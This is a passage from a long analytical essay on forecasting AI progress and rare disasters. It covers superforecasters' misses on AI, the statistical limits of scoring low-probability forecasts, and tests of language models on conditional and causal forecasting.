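There is much less evidence about how well AI systems forecast AI. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, but his main example for AI systems is a 5% forecast on the Millennium Prize problems. Nobody appears to have published a large test comparing language-model forecasters with people and with trend extrapolation on questions about AI progress.

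Tests on general questions suggest that ordinary language models don't share a bias toward the status quo. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast resolved yes/no questions. Their average forecasts were 7, 12 and 14 percentage points above the share of events that happened, and all three models were much less accurate than Metaculus's crowd. Lee and colleagues also found that models gave too much probability to rare events in simulated worlds.

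The systems that now compete with top forecasters may have corrected this tendency, or even overcorrected it. They might still underestimate AI because their training data ends months before anyone uses them, so their knowledge of AI comes from a time when it was weaker. Searching the news can fix this only if the model looks for recent results and gives them enough weight. A fair test would give the same system matched sets of questions about AI and about other fast-changing subjects, with and without a summary of recent progress.

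*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) and *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) study the narrower task of predicting the results of individual experiments. A model could be good at this and still misjudge how soon many such results will add up to a milestone.

### Does a quiet record favour people who expect no change?

One explanation for the superforecasters' poor results on AI is that they earned their status on questions where little usually happened. Good Judgment regards not being swayed by dramatic news as a discipline. Its example is a banking collapse in 2023, after which superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts for US interest rates and were right. That habit is useful for most political and economic questions, but it could lead to poor forecasts in a field that changes quickly.

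This could happen even with a proper scoring rule. Suppose a record has 100 questions about whether something will change. The true chance of change is 5% on 95 of them and 60% on the other five, which concern fast-moving fields. A cautious forecaster says 5% every time. An alert forecaster recognises all five fast-moving fields but also mistakes five quiet ones for fast-moving, and says 60% on those ten questions.

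| Expected Brier score | Cautious | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Five questions on fast-moving fields | 0.543 | 0.240 |

The two forecasters tie overall. If the alert one made a sixth false alarm, the cautious one would rank first, because there were too few fast-moving questions for the cautious one's mistakes on them to outweigh the false alarms. This doesn't mean that wrong probabilities earn better Brier scores. But someone who hired the cautious forecaster to predict AI progress because of that ranking would get bad advice.

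Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In the XPT, superforecasters expected less change than experts on both AI and climate technology. In LEAP, they expected AI to use 6% of US electricity by 2030 and 10% by 2040, while experts expected 7% and 12%.

Superforecasters also began with lower expectations of AI's overall importance. On LEAP's scale, 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered twice, about nine months apart, experts' average expectation for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups shrank by more than half. Superforecasters may have started out too cautious, or they may follow AI less closely and have had more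 to learn.

Other results are hard to explain by a general habit of expecting no change. The XPT participants overestimated progress in climate technology, with superforecasters expecting about 30 times as much carbon removal as there was. Individual forecasters were also less accurate than the "no change" rule across the resolved questions, which would be surprising if their main fault was predicting too little change.

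Superforecasters sometimes expect more from AI than experts do. In LEAP, they predicted that drugs discovered by AI would make up 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs by 2040, while experts predicted 25%. They also expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench sooner than experts and the public did, and AI has probably already caught up. Superforecasters know forecasting well, which suggests that knowledge of the subject affects forecasts, as well as temperament.

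Forecasters with good records also disagree with each other about AI. In January 2023, the forecasting team Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or similarly transformative AI by 2030, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A few months earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

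### Other explanations for the misses

Status-quo records also can't explain why people without them made the same mistake. Domain experts in the XPT assigned an average probability of only 24.6% to the AI results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021, and that experts underestimated it by even more in the follow-up for 2023. A preference for the status quo explains, at most, why superforecasters did worse than experts in some comparisons, and the larger error that both groups made needs another explanation.

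That cause may be that progress sped up. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If scores keep doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is followed by rises to 8% and 16%, so a forecast that adds two points each time is soon far too low.

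The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey suggest the same thing. A forecast of no change would have been about $5 billion, and the median forecast was $16 billion. Respondents expected rapid growth but didn't expect it to accelerate.

A long list of misses is weaker evidence of poor forecasting if the misses share a cause. Results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the length of software tasks AI can complete all depend on how good the leading models are, and Epoch AI notes that scores on such tests tend to rise together. Forecasters who underestimated all three in 2025 might have made a single mistake about one trend.

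Still, several years of errors are stronger evidence than one error, even if they share a cause. Forecasters in 2025 could have learned from the results of the earlier contests, and Cotra had seen the previous year's results when she made her 2026 forecast. The AI Digest's readers came close on benchmarks in 2025, so forecasters haven't underestimated progress every time. The evidence is strong enough to expect some underestimation next year, but not to say how much.

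Lists of past surprises also depend on who compiles them. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that collects prominent public predictions, gives the opposite impression. Four of the five predictions that had settled by September 2026 were wrong because their dates were too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The only correct one was about the olympiad gold medal. Bold predictions attract attention, so a list of prominent ones will contain many that were too fast.

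Surveys that fix their questions in advance are better evidence, and their results are mixed. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's capabilities and revenue would grow. But the AI Digest's readers overestimated public concern about technology, and Todd reports that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by now. That success deserves limited credit, because a forecaster who always expects no change would also have been right. Still, it is a reason not to raise every AI forecast by the same amount.

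The shared failure to anticipate faster progress probably explains more than superforecasters' attachment to the status quo does. A stronger test would rank the same people separately on slow-changing and fast-changing subjects other than AI, then compare how well each ranking predicts their accuracy on AI. If superforecasters had learned from past questions to expect too little change, the ranking from fast-changing subjects should predict that accuracy much better.

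More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom, to which experts gave a 9% chance. Until then, someone choosing a forecaster for AI capabilities should give more weight to the forecaster's record on AI questions than to their overall record, and check whether their AI forecasts were more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

Even a good record on AI capabilities may not extend to AI's effects on society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people earned their reputations by trusting straight lines on logarithmic charts to continue, and that this method doesn't work for politics or culture. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and roughly how large training runs would become, but most of his political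 and cultural predictions failed.

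## Can a track record show skill at forecasting rare disasters?

Telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk takes far more resolved questions than most track records contain. Suppose many events each have a true probability of 1%. An accurate forecaster says 1% every time, while a complacent one says 0.1%. The complacent forecaster's estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but their expected Brier scores differ by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

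The complacent forecaster scores better by 0.000099 on each event that doesn't happen, and the accurate forecaster scores better by 0.0179 on each one that does. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.00179 per question, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors only after about 1,950 independent questions. Even then, the measured gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance. An 80% chance of reaching that threshold would require about 3,900 questions. The Good Judgment Project asked a little over 100 questions a season and tried to leave out events this unlikely.

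The log score makes better use of the same outcomes. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable one forecaster made the outcomes than the other did. The accurate forecaster's expected advantage per question is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141

After 213 questions the expected total is 3.0, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. (Two standard errors is a different standard of proof, and the log score would need about 1,070 questions to reach it.) But the expected total is an average over very different results, as the table shows.

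| Events among 213 questions | Chance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 7 to 1 for the complacent forecaster |
| One | 25% | 1.5 to 1 for the accurate forecaster |
| Two | 27% | 15 to 1 for the accurate forecaster |
| Three or more | 36% | About 150 to 1 or more for the accurate forecaster |

So about one time in eight, the record would point to the wrong person, and fairly strongly.

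Being able to answer 2,000 questions in a day doesn't help a language model show skill at forecasting rare disasters if there is only one relevant outcome a year. If one forecaster puts the annual chance of an AI disaster at 3% and another at 0.03%, each year without a disaster favours the lower forecast by only 1.03 to 1. About a century without a disaster would favour it by 20 to 1. A single disaster would favour the higher forecast by 100 to 1, but that evidence would come too late for anyone to act on the forecast.

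### What a quiet period can rule out

If an event has probability p each year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 quiet years, an annual risk of up to about 3% is still plausible, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 quiet years.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the rule of three, those 81 years are compatible with an annual risk as high as 3.7%, which would make nuclear war almost certain within a century, but also with an annual risk of 0.01%, or about 1% per century. A track record is even less useful for human extinction, because nobody would survive to record that a forecast had been wrong.

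Asking more questions about the same period helps less than one might expect, because disasters often have shared causes. A tournament could ask each year whether a new pandemic will kill more than 10,000 people in each of 100 countries. After 20 years it would have 2,000 resolved questions, but if one pandemic would turn most of the answers to Yes together, it has observed little more than 20 trials. With a correlation of ρ between questions in the same year and m questions a year, the equivalent number of independent questions is

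n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 questions provide only as much information as about 183 independent ones. Questions about AI disasters would probably be correlated too, since the same few models run in many companies and countries.

Shared causes also make it hard to interpret a single surprise, such as AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in a year when leading forecasters had given it a 5% chance. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a forecaster's 5% forecasts are sound, and thinks that otherwise such events happen 25% of the time. One surprise should lower that confidence to 64%. But if the surprise was one of 20 independent events that the forecaster had called 5% likely, and the other 19 didn't happen, confidence should rise to over 99%. People remember the surprise but rarely count the events that didn't happen. Either way, the result is very weak evidence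 about the forecaster's 0.1% forecasts, which may come from different reasoning.

### Evidence on forecasts below 5%

There is little direct evidence about how well people judge small probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, acknowledged that nobody had tested whether the methods that produced superforecasters could produce teams able to deal with extreme risks. They expected the benefit of those methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer.

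In three years of data from a geopolitical tournament with thousands of participants, forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. They were overconfident by about 3%, and the gap was largest in their most confident forecasts. A gap of three percentage points hardly matters for a forecast of 40%, but if it applied to forecasts of 1%, the events would happen 4% of the time.

Prediction markets have enough contracts to test small probabilities more directly. About 4,000 independent contracts could show whether events priced at 0.2% happen 0.1% of the time. But a low price can overstate an event's probability even when traders know better. Someone who buys "No" for 98 cents on a contract that settles in a year can earn only about 2%. Unless the platform pays interest, a savings account might pay more, so a price of 2% can persist for an event that everyone considers almost impossible.

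The way a researcher asks for a small probability can greatly change the answer. In experiments on unlikely hazards, psychologists found that people's estimates depended strongly on whether they were filling in "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". The Forecasting Research Institute saw a similar effect when it surveyed the public for the XPT. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, and that forecasting low probabilities "is very little studied". The employee expected superforecasters to be less easily misled by the difference between probabilities and odds.

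Some answer formats prevent forecasters from expressing small differences in probability. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. The original instructions told forecasters to round down to zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of answers were zero. Someone who thought a risk was 4% therefore gave the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million. Metaculus has a much finer scale, but its lower limit of 0.1% still prevents anyone from entering 0.03%.

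Developers of forecasting bots often set a higher limit. When Metaculus surveyed the builders of bots in its autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize winners capped their bots' probabilities. Among the winners, capping correlated with the final score at 0.48. The survey was small and covered many habits, so luck may have exaggerated the correlation, but there is a good reason for capping to work.

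Suppose a bot forecasts 0.1% on every question but misreads one in a hundred, and in those cases the event is certain to happen. If its developer raises the forecast to 2%, the bot loses 1.9 points on Metaculus's logarithmic scale each time it has read the question correctly and the event doesn't happen, but saves 300 points each time it has misread the question. On average, it gains about 1.1 points per question. However, a bot that never goes below 2% gives the same forecast for a risk of one in 100 as for a risk of one in a million, so its good score can't show that it can distinguish between them.

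Capping is a crude allowance for the chance of being badly wrong, and careful scientific estimates need such an allowance too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

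Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster from an experiment at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and in that case the risk is one in 1,000, the total risk is about one in a million. Almost all of that comes from rough guesses about how likely the argument is to be flawed and how high the risk would be if it were. Ord and his co-authors use the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. A calculation can reduce the need for a track record, but the smaller the calculated risk, the more the total depends on untested judgments.

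### Accuracy over long horizons

Many of the most important disaster questions are about events decades away, and most track records cover only months. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog analysis by niplav, examined more than 90,000 forecasts from Metaculus and the hobbyist site PredictionBook, made between a day and ten years ahead. Forecasts on any given question became more accurate as the answer approached. But across different questions, those with longer time spans had slightly better scores than shorter ones on PredictionBook and about the same scores on Metaculus.

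On PredictionBook, forecasts made more than five years ahead had a better average Brier score (0.140) than those made less than a year ahead (0.162), but this doesn't mean the distant future is easier to predict. If the forecasters had been perfectly calibrated, the probabilities they gave would have produced expected scores of 0.118 and 0.138, so the excess error was nearly the same, 0.022 and 0.024. Almost all the improvement came from people giving more extreme probabilities to the long-range questions, many of which were probably about dramatic changes that seldom happen.

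niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. Depending on the method and the data, the answer ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, far longer than the age of the universe. Fitting curves to mixed sets of questions clearly can't settle the matter. niplav knew of no large set of resolved forecasts made more than ten years ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that are a rare, though small, source of evidence on longer periods. Participants estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes to borders. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other participants, and they also beat base rates calculated with hindsight. On borders, specialists did no better than the others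 (0.097 against 0.092).

The nuclear result is encouraging, but it depends on only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers' statistical test treated 126 combinations of country, survey year and time span as separate observations, although many of them covered the same events. The p-value, below 0.001, therefore overstates the strength of the evidence. The researchers attribute any predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

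Participants in 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, specialists in nuclear proliferation said 11% for the next 25 years and the others said 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores, but that outcome was only about 1.1 times as likely under their average forecast as under the others' (0.89/0.82). Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had begun by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73.

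For this reason they recommend log scores for catastrophic risks, so that forecasters have more to lose by dismissing them. That would improve the incentives, but it can't make up for the lack of events to score.

### The dispute over extreme losses

Even a forecaster with perfect probabilities might be a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, has made this objection to forecasting tournaments for more than a decade. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who expects the market to go up but bets that it will go down. If there is a 90% chance of a 1% rise and a 10% chance of a 20% fall, both the prediction and the bet are right. Someone who bet on a rise every time would be right nine times out of ten but lose money overall.

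Disasters raise the same problem because "a war" may kill 200 people or millions. In their reply to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from events larger than some threshold K as

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

where P(x) is the probability of a loss greater than x. A yes/no question about the threshold tests only P(K). The integral depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger. With the fat-tailed distributions that Taleb and colleagues have in mind, P(x) is proportional to x to the power −α, and a smaller α means that extreme losses are more common.

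If α is above 1, the average loss among events that pass the threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. If α is 3 for the first and 1.15 for the second, their average tolls when they pass the threshold are 1.5 million and about 7.7 million. A forecaster who says 1% for both is perfectly accurate, but the forecasts don't show that the second kind kills about five times as many people on average when it passes the threshold.

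Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for wars and pandemics, so the formula gives no finite average. In practice, deaths can't exceed the world's population, but the worst cases still account for most of the expected deaths. An error in probability also leads to a larger error in size. When α is 0.5, a forecaster whose probability is wrong by a factor of ten will be wrong by a factor of 100 about the size of event that has that probability.

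Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answer that the tournaments were meant to improve answers to questions that would resolve soon, not to measure extreme risks. They argue that the skill still helps forecasters notice warning signs. In a hypothetical example loosely based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 16% of the other cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. A government could then decide how many false alarms to accept.

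Their stronger point is that precaution needs probabilities too. Without some way to dismiss far-fetched dangers, anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if warning signs had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues reply by asking whether any practical decision would change if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%.

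The two sides disagree even about what an earlier attempt to collaborate established. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers cite it as recognising that the approaches complement each other, while Taleb and colleagues say it claims the opposite. The abstract of Taleb and Tetlock (2013), *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, says that yes/no bets capture most real-world exposures poorly, which fits Taleb's account better.

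Tetlock and his co-authors also challenged Taleb to be open about how well his strategies for protecting investors against crashes had performed. Taleb and his co-authors replied that drawing a general conclusion from a single track record is unscientific, and that trading records can hide extreme risks. That is a fair reply, but it applies equally to the record of anyone who has correctly predicted quiet years.

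Taleb is right that a good score at one threshold is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate expected losses. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking about several thresholds, such as 1,000, a million and 100 million deaths, much as the VIEWS contest scored whole distributions of deaths from armed conflict. But they can't check the shape of the distribution beyond the largest events that have occurred. Taleb's preferred tool, extreme value theory, estimates that shape from past extremes. Records of wars and epidemics go back centuries, but there is no comparable history of AI disasters, so both approaches depend on untested judgment when applied to them.

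### Consistency checks

When outcomes can't show which forecaster is right, a probability alone isn't a reason to believe any of them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this by imagining that its two authors gave an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence. Researchers have proposed several ways to test forecasters without waiting for the outcomes.

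One way to assess people who forecast rare disasters is to check that their probabilities fit together. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) distinguish coherence (obeying the rules of logic and probability) from correspondence (agreeing with the facts) in *How generalizable is good judgment?* A forecaster who gives a lower probability to war anywhere in the world than to war in Europe is incoherent, and we can tell this without waiting to see whether a war happens.

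A more demanding test compares forecasts of the same risk over different periods. If the risk is a constant f each year and the years are independent, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% annual risk becomes 63.4% over a century, but people who pay little attention to the period may say 1% for the century as well. The table uses the formula to show what each group's 1997 forecast of nuclear war within ten years implies for longer periods.

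| Period | Specialists' forecast | Implied by their 10-year forecast | Others' forecast | Implied by their 10-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' average forecasts are close to what a constant risk would imply, while the non-specialists' averages rise much too slowly to fit one. The non-specialists may have failed to think through the longer periods, or they may have expected the danger to fade. Averaging can also make a group's forecasts rise more slowly when its members disagree strongly.

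Forecasters who are more coherent may also be more accurate, but the evidence is limited. Tetlock and colleagues found that proliferation specialists, who were more accurate, also stayed closest to the compounding formula. However, in a regression across both subjects, they found no significant link between expertise and following the formula (p = 0.31).

A consistency check can expose careless forecasts, but it can't show which of two consistent forecasts is more accurate. A forecaster who puts the risk of an AI disaster at 3% a year and 26% over a decade would pass, and so would one who puts it at 0.03% a year and 0.3% over a decade.

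### Near-term indicators

Another substitute is to score forecasts of earlier events that would make the disaster more or less likely. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests arranging these events in a tree. In its illustration, there is a 50% chance that AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030. If it does, the chance of global economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45%; if not, the chance is 10%. Further branches lead to the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070.

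The evidence ratio measures how informative an indicator is. It compares forecasts made on the assumption that the indicator happens with forecasts made on the assumption that it doesn't, and divides the difference between the two averages by the typical spread of opinion within each set. In the example, the averages differ by 35 percentage points. If forecasters within each set typically differed by ten points, the ratio would be 3.5. For an irrelevant event, such as the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, it would be close to zero.

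Good indicators are hard to find because the most informative events are often very unlikely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the chance of a wider nuclear war, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock put its probability below 0.001%. A naval skirmish with a few deaths is much more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would change the long-run risk only slightly.

Accuracy on indicators shows that a forecaster understands the early steps toward a disaster, but it doesn't test the link from those steps to the disaster itself. Suppose two forecasters give an indicator a 50% chance. One thinks the chance of disaster is 6% if the indicator happens, and the other thinks it is 0.06%. Both think the risk is otherwise negligible. Their overall forecasts are 3% and 0.03%, but they get the same score on the indicator. A high evidence ratio doesn't test the link either, because it measures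 what forecasters believe about the link, and they may all be wrong.

An indicator is more useful when the two sides disagree about how likely it is. If people who expect disaster give it a 60% chance and sceptics give it 20%, seeing it happen favours the first group by 3 to 1, at least on that part of their argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* includes plans to study the tournament's early-warning questions, such as spending on the largest AI experiment, and to develop better ones. So far, accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions has shown no clear relation to beliefs about long-run risk.

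### Forecasting what other experts will say

Reciprocal scoring gives feedback within days by asking skilled forecasters to predict other people's forecasts. Organisers randomly divide the forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. In theory, if the teams can't communicate and expect each other to work hard, their best strategy is to look for the true answer, because that is the answer the other team is most likely to give. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite an earlier experiment in which such predictions were often as accurate as direct forecasts of the events.

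The method can show that a forecaster understands how other well-informed people reason. In the XPT, people who were especially worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. That error might matter to someone choosing an adviser, but it has no bearing on whether the worried group was right about the risk.

Agreement between teams doesn't prove accuracy either. If both teams say 3% and the true risk is 0.03%, both get perfect scores. The scoring can even discourage forecasters from using better information. A forecaster who has strong evidence for 0.3%, but expects the other team to miss it and say 3%, will score better by saying 3%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared misconceptions. They propose pairing each prediction of another team's view with a direct forecast of the event, then checking the two against each other as questions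 resolve. This could show how well the method works a year or two ahead, but they say nobody yet knows how quickly its value fades over longer periods.

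## How far can strategic advice rely on language-model forecasters?

A precaution is worth taking if the probability of disaster is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a company can spend $5 million to prevent an accident that would cost $1 billion. The ratio is 0.5%, so the company should spend the money if the chance of the accident is 1% and keep it if the chance is 0.1%. If managers think the chance is 0.1% when it is actually 1%, they save $5 million but take on an expected loss of $10 million.

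Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% would be hard to distinguish on a leaderboard without thousands of resolved questions, because the Brier score in effect averages over every decision that someone might base on a forecast. If all cost-to-loss ratios from 0 to 100% were equally common, acting on a forecast of f when the true probability was p would waste an average of (f − p)²/2 of the loss at stake, which is half the Brier penalty. The two forecasts lead to different choices only at ratios between 0.1% and 1%, which make up less than 1% of the range.

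A good track record is more useful when the ratio is closer to 50%. A company that should act if an event is more than 40% likely mostly needs a forecaster who can tell a 20% chance from a 60% chance, and a contest with a few hundred questions can measure that fairly well. Metaculus presents its FutureEval contests as a guide to how far to trust AIs that call an event likely, or a risk "improbable enough to ignore safely". The contests are good evidence about whether to trust an AI that calls an event likely, but very weak evidence about whether to trust one that says a risk can be ignored.

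### Conditional forecasts

Planners often need a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event if another happens. For example, an investor might ask how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Prediction markets offer few such questions, partly because they have to refund every bet when the condition isn't met. AI forecasters don't have this problem, and several companies offer conditional forecasts.

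Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested language models on conditional questions around late 2025. The models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a conditional question. The institute doesn't appear to have published the test's design or numbers, so it is hard to say how serious the problem was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

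More recent tests have published numbers. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues gave 24 models a report on a game of FreeCiv and asked how likely various later events were. They then revealed one true fact about what happened after the report and asked again. They also replayed each game to measure how often the event happened when the fact was true. The table shows how far three kinds of forecast were from those frequencies.

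| Forecast | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model beat the base rate, but conditional reasoning probably wasn't the main difficulty. The models would have done about as badly if they had kept their original answers. When the fact should have moved a forecast by more than five percentage points, models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, though often by the wrong amount. They also did worse than the base rate on ordinary FreeCiv questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. The base rate had the advantage of using results from other games, which the models hadn't seen.

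An earlier pilot also suggests that phrasing a question as a conditional doesn't by itself make models' forecasts worse. In June, Lee and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when they added a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was that a civilization had switched its government to a republic, the score was 0.360, worse than always forecasting 50%. This was a small test of one model, but it suggests that the hard part is predicting what a change will do.

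### Causal forecasts

Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to bad advice, because "if X happens, Y is likely" doesn't mean that X causes Y. In an essay from July, Alexander imagines advising the Democrats on whether to nominate Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for president. If the party is more likely to choose a socialist during an economic crisis, and voters blame the Republicans for the crisis, then Ocasio-Cortez's nomination is a sign that the Democrats will win. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis and the other probabilities are as follows.

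| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Party nominates Ocasio-Cortez rather than Newsom | 90% | 5% |
| Ocasio-Cortez wins if nominated | 90% | 40% |
| Newsom wins if nominated | 95% | 50% |

If the party nominates Ocasio-Cortez, there is an 82% chance that a crisis is under way, so the correct conditional forecast is an 81% chance of winning. For Newsom it is 51%. But Newsom is the stronger candidate both in a crisis and without one. To compare the candidates fairly, the adviser has to keep the chance of a crisis at 20% for both:

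P(win if the party chooses X) = Σ P(win given X and circumstances z) × P(z)

This gives Newsom a 59% chance and Ocasio-Cortez 50%. A party that relied on the conditional forecasts would lower its chance of winning by nine percentage points, even though every forecast was accurate.

An AI forecaster could do this calculation for many circumstances at once. Ten yes/no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for a machine. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this and that nobody has studied how well it works. Somebody still has to choose the right circumstances. If they leave out an important one, the bias remains. Holding fixed something that the nomination itself affects, such as later donations, would hide part of the candidate's effect.

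Past decisions can mislead forecasters in the same way. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines whether language models allow for this when they write code to predict risks to children from past records. Suppose 30% of high-risk children come to harm without help and 5% with it, and social workers help 90% of them. Only 7.5% of the high-risk children in the records will have come to harm. If 10% of lower-risk children come to harm and none get help, a model that predicts the recorded outcomes will rank the high-risk children as safer. Social workers who followed its ranking would withdraw help from the children who need it most.

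FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, offers separate tools for the two kinds of question. Its guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, tells users to choose the causal tool for anything they control, such as how much to fund a project. Alexander says the company added explicitly causal forecasts after reading a draft of his essay. Having a separate tool is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the causal forecasts are accurate.

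### Measuring causal forecasts

We can't check most causal forecasts against real events, because we never see what would have happened if, say, a party had nominated someone else. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the strategy game FreeCiv instead. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's government, and replay it many times. They can then compare the results with those from replays in which the government changed without their intervention. The difference shows how misleading a forecast of what happens if the government changes would be to someone deciding whether to change it.

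The institute hasn't yet published this comparison. The June pilot altered saved games, and all nine models forecast the altered games better when they knew about the change. The November test used only naturally occurring events for its conditional questions and simulated epidemics for its causal ones. Each simulation had 5,000 people and a vaccine that cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. The models had to predict the number of new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of people were vaccinated.

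All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but that is a very weak baseline. On the same epidemics without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast from textbook equations that used only the information in the report. A planner with access to a good specialist model should therefore use that model as the baseline for judging language models' forecasts.

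Models do worse when a change goes beyond anything in their data. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested models' forecasts of simulated systems after a sudden change. All the models forecast well when the change repeated something in the system's history, but their skill dropped sharply when the change was larger than any before it. This matters for strategy because many major policies, such as a treaty limiting AI, have no close precedent.

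Field experiments allow a test with real people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to predict the results of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, from the researchers' preregistered plans. The models couldn't search the web, and the results came out after their stated knowledge cutoffs. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its error was about 39% lower than the better baseline's, and some of the remaining error was noise in the experiments.

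This is the best evidence so far that language models can help with policy. However, Vivalt didn't ask people to forecast the same results, so we don't know whether the models beat experienced economists. Studies with detailed plans may also be the easiest to predict. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which compares model predictions with vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden, notes that models may overestimate the size of an effect even when they reproduce the main results. A funder who relied on such a forecast could spend too much on a programme that has only a small effect.

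### How large could it be?

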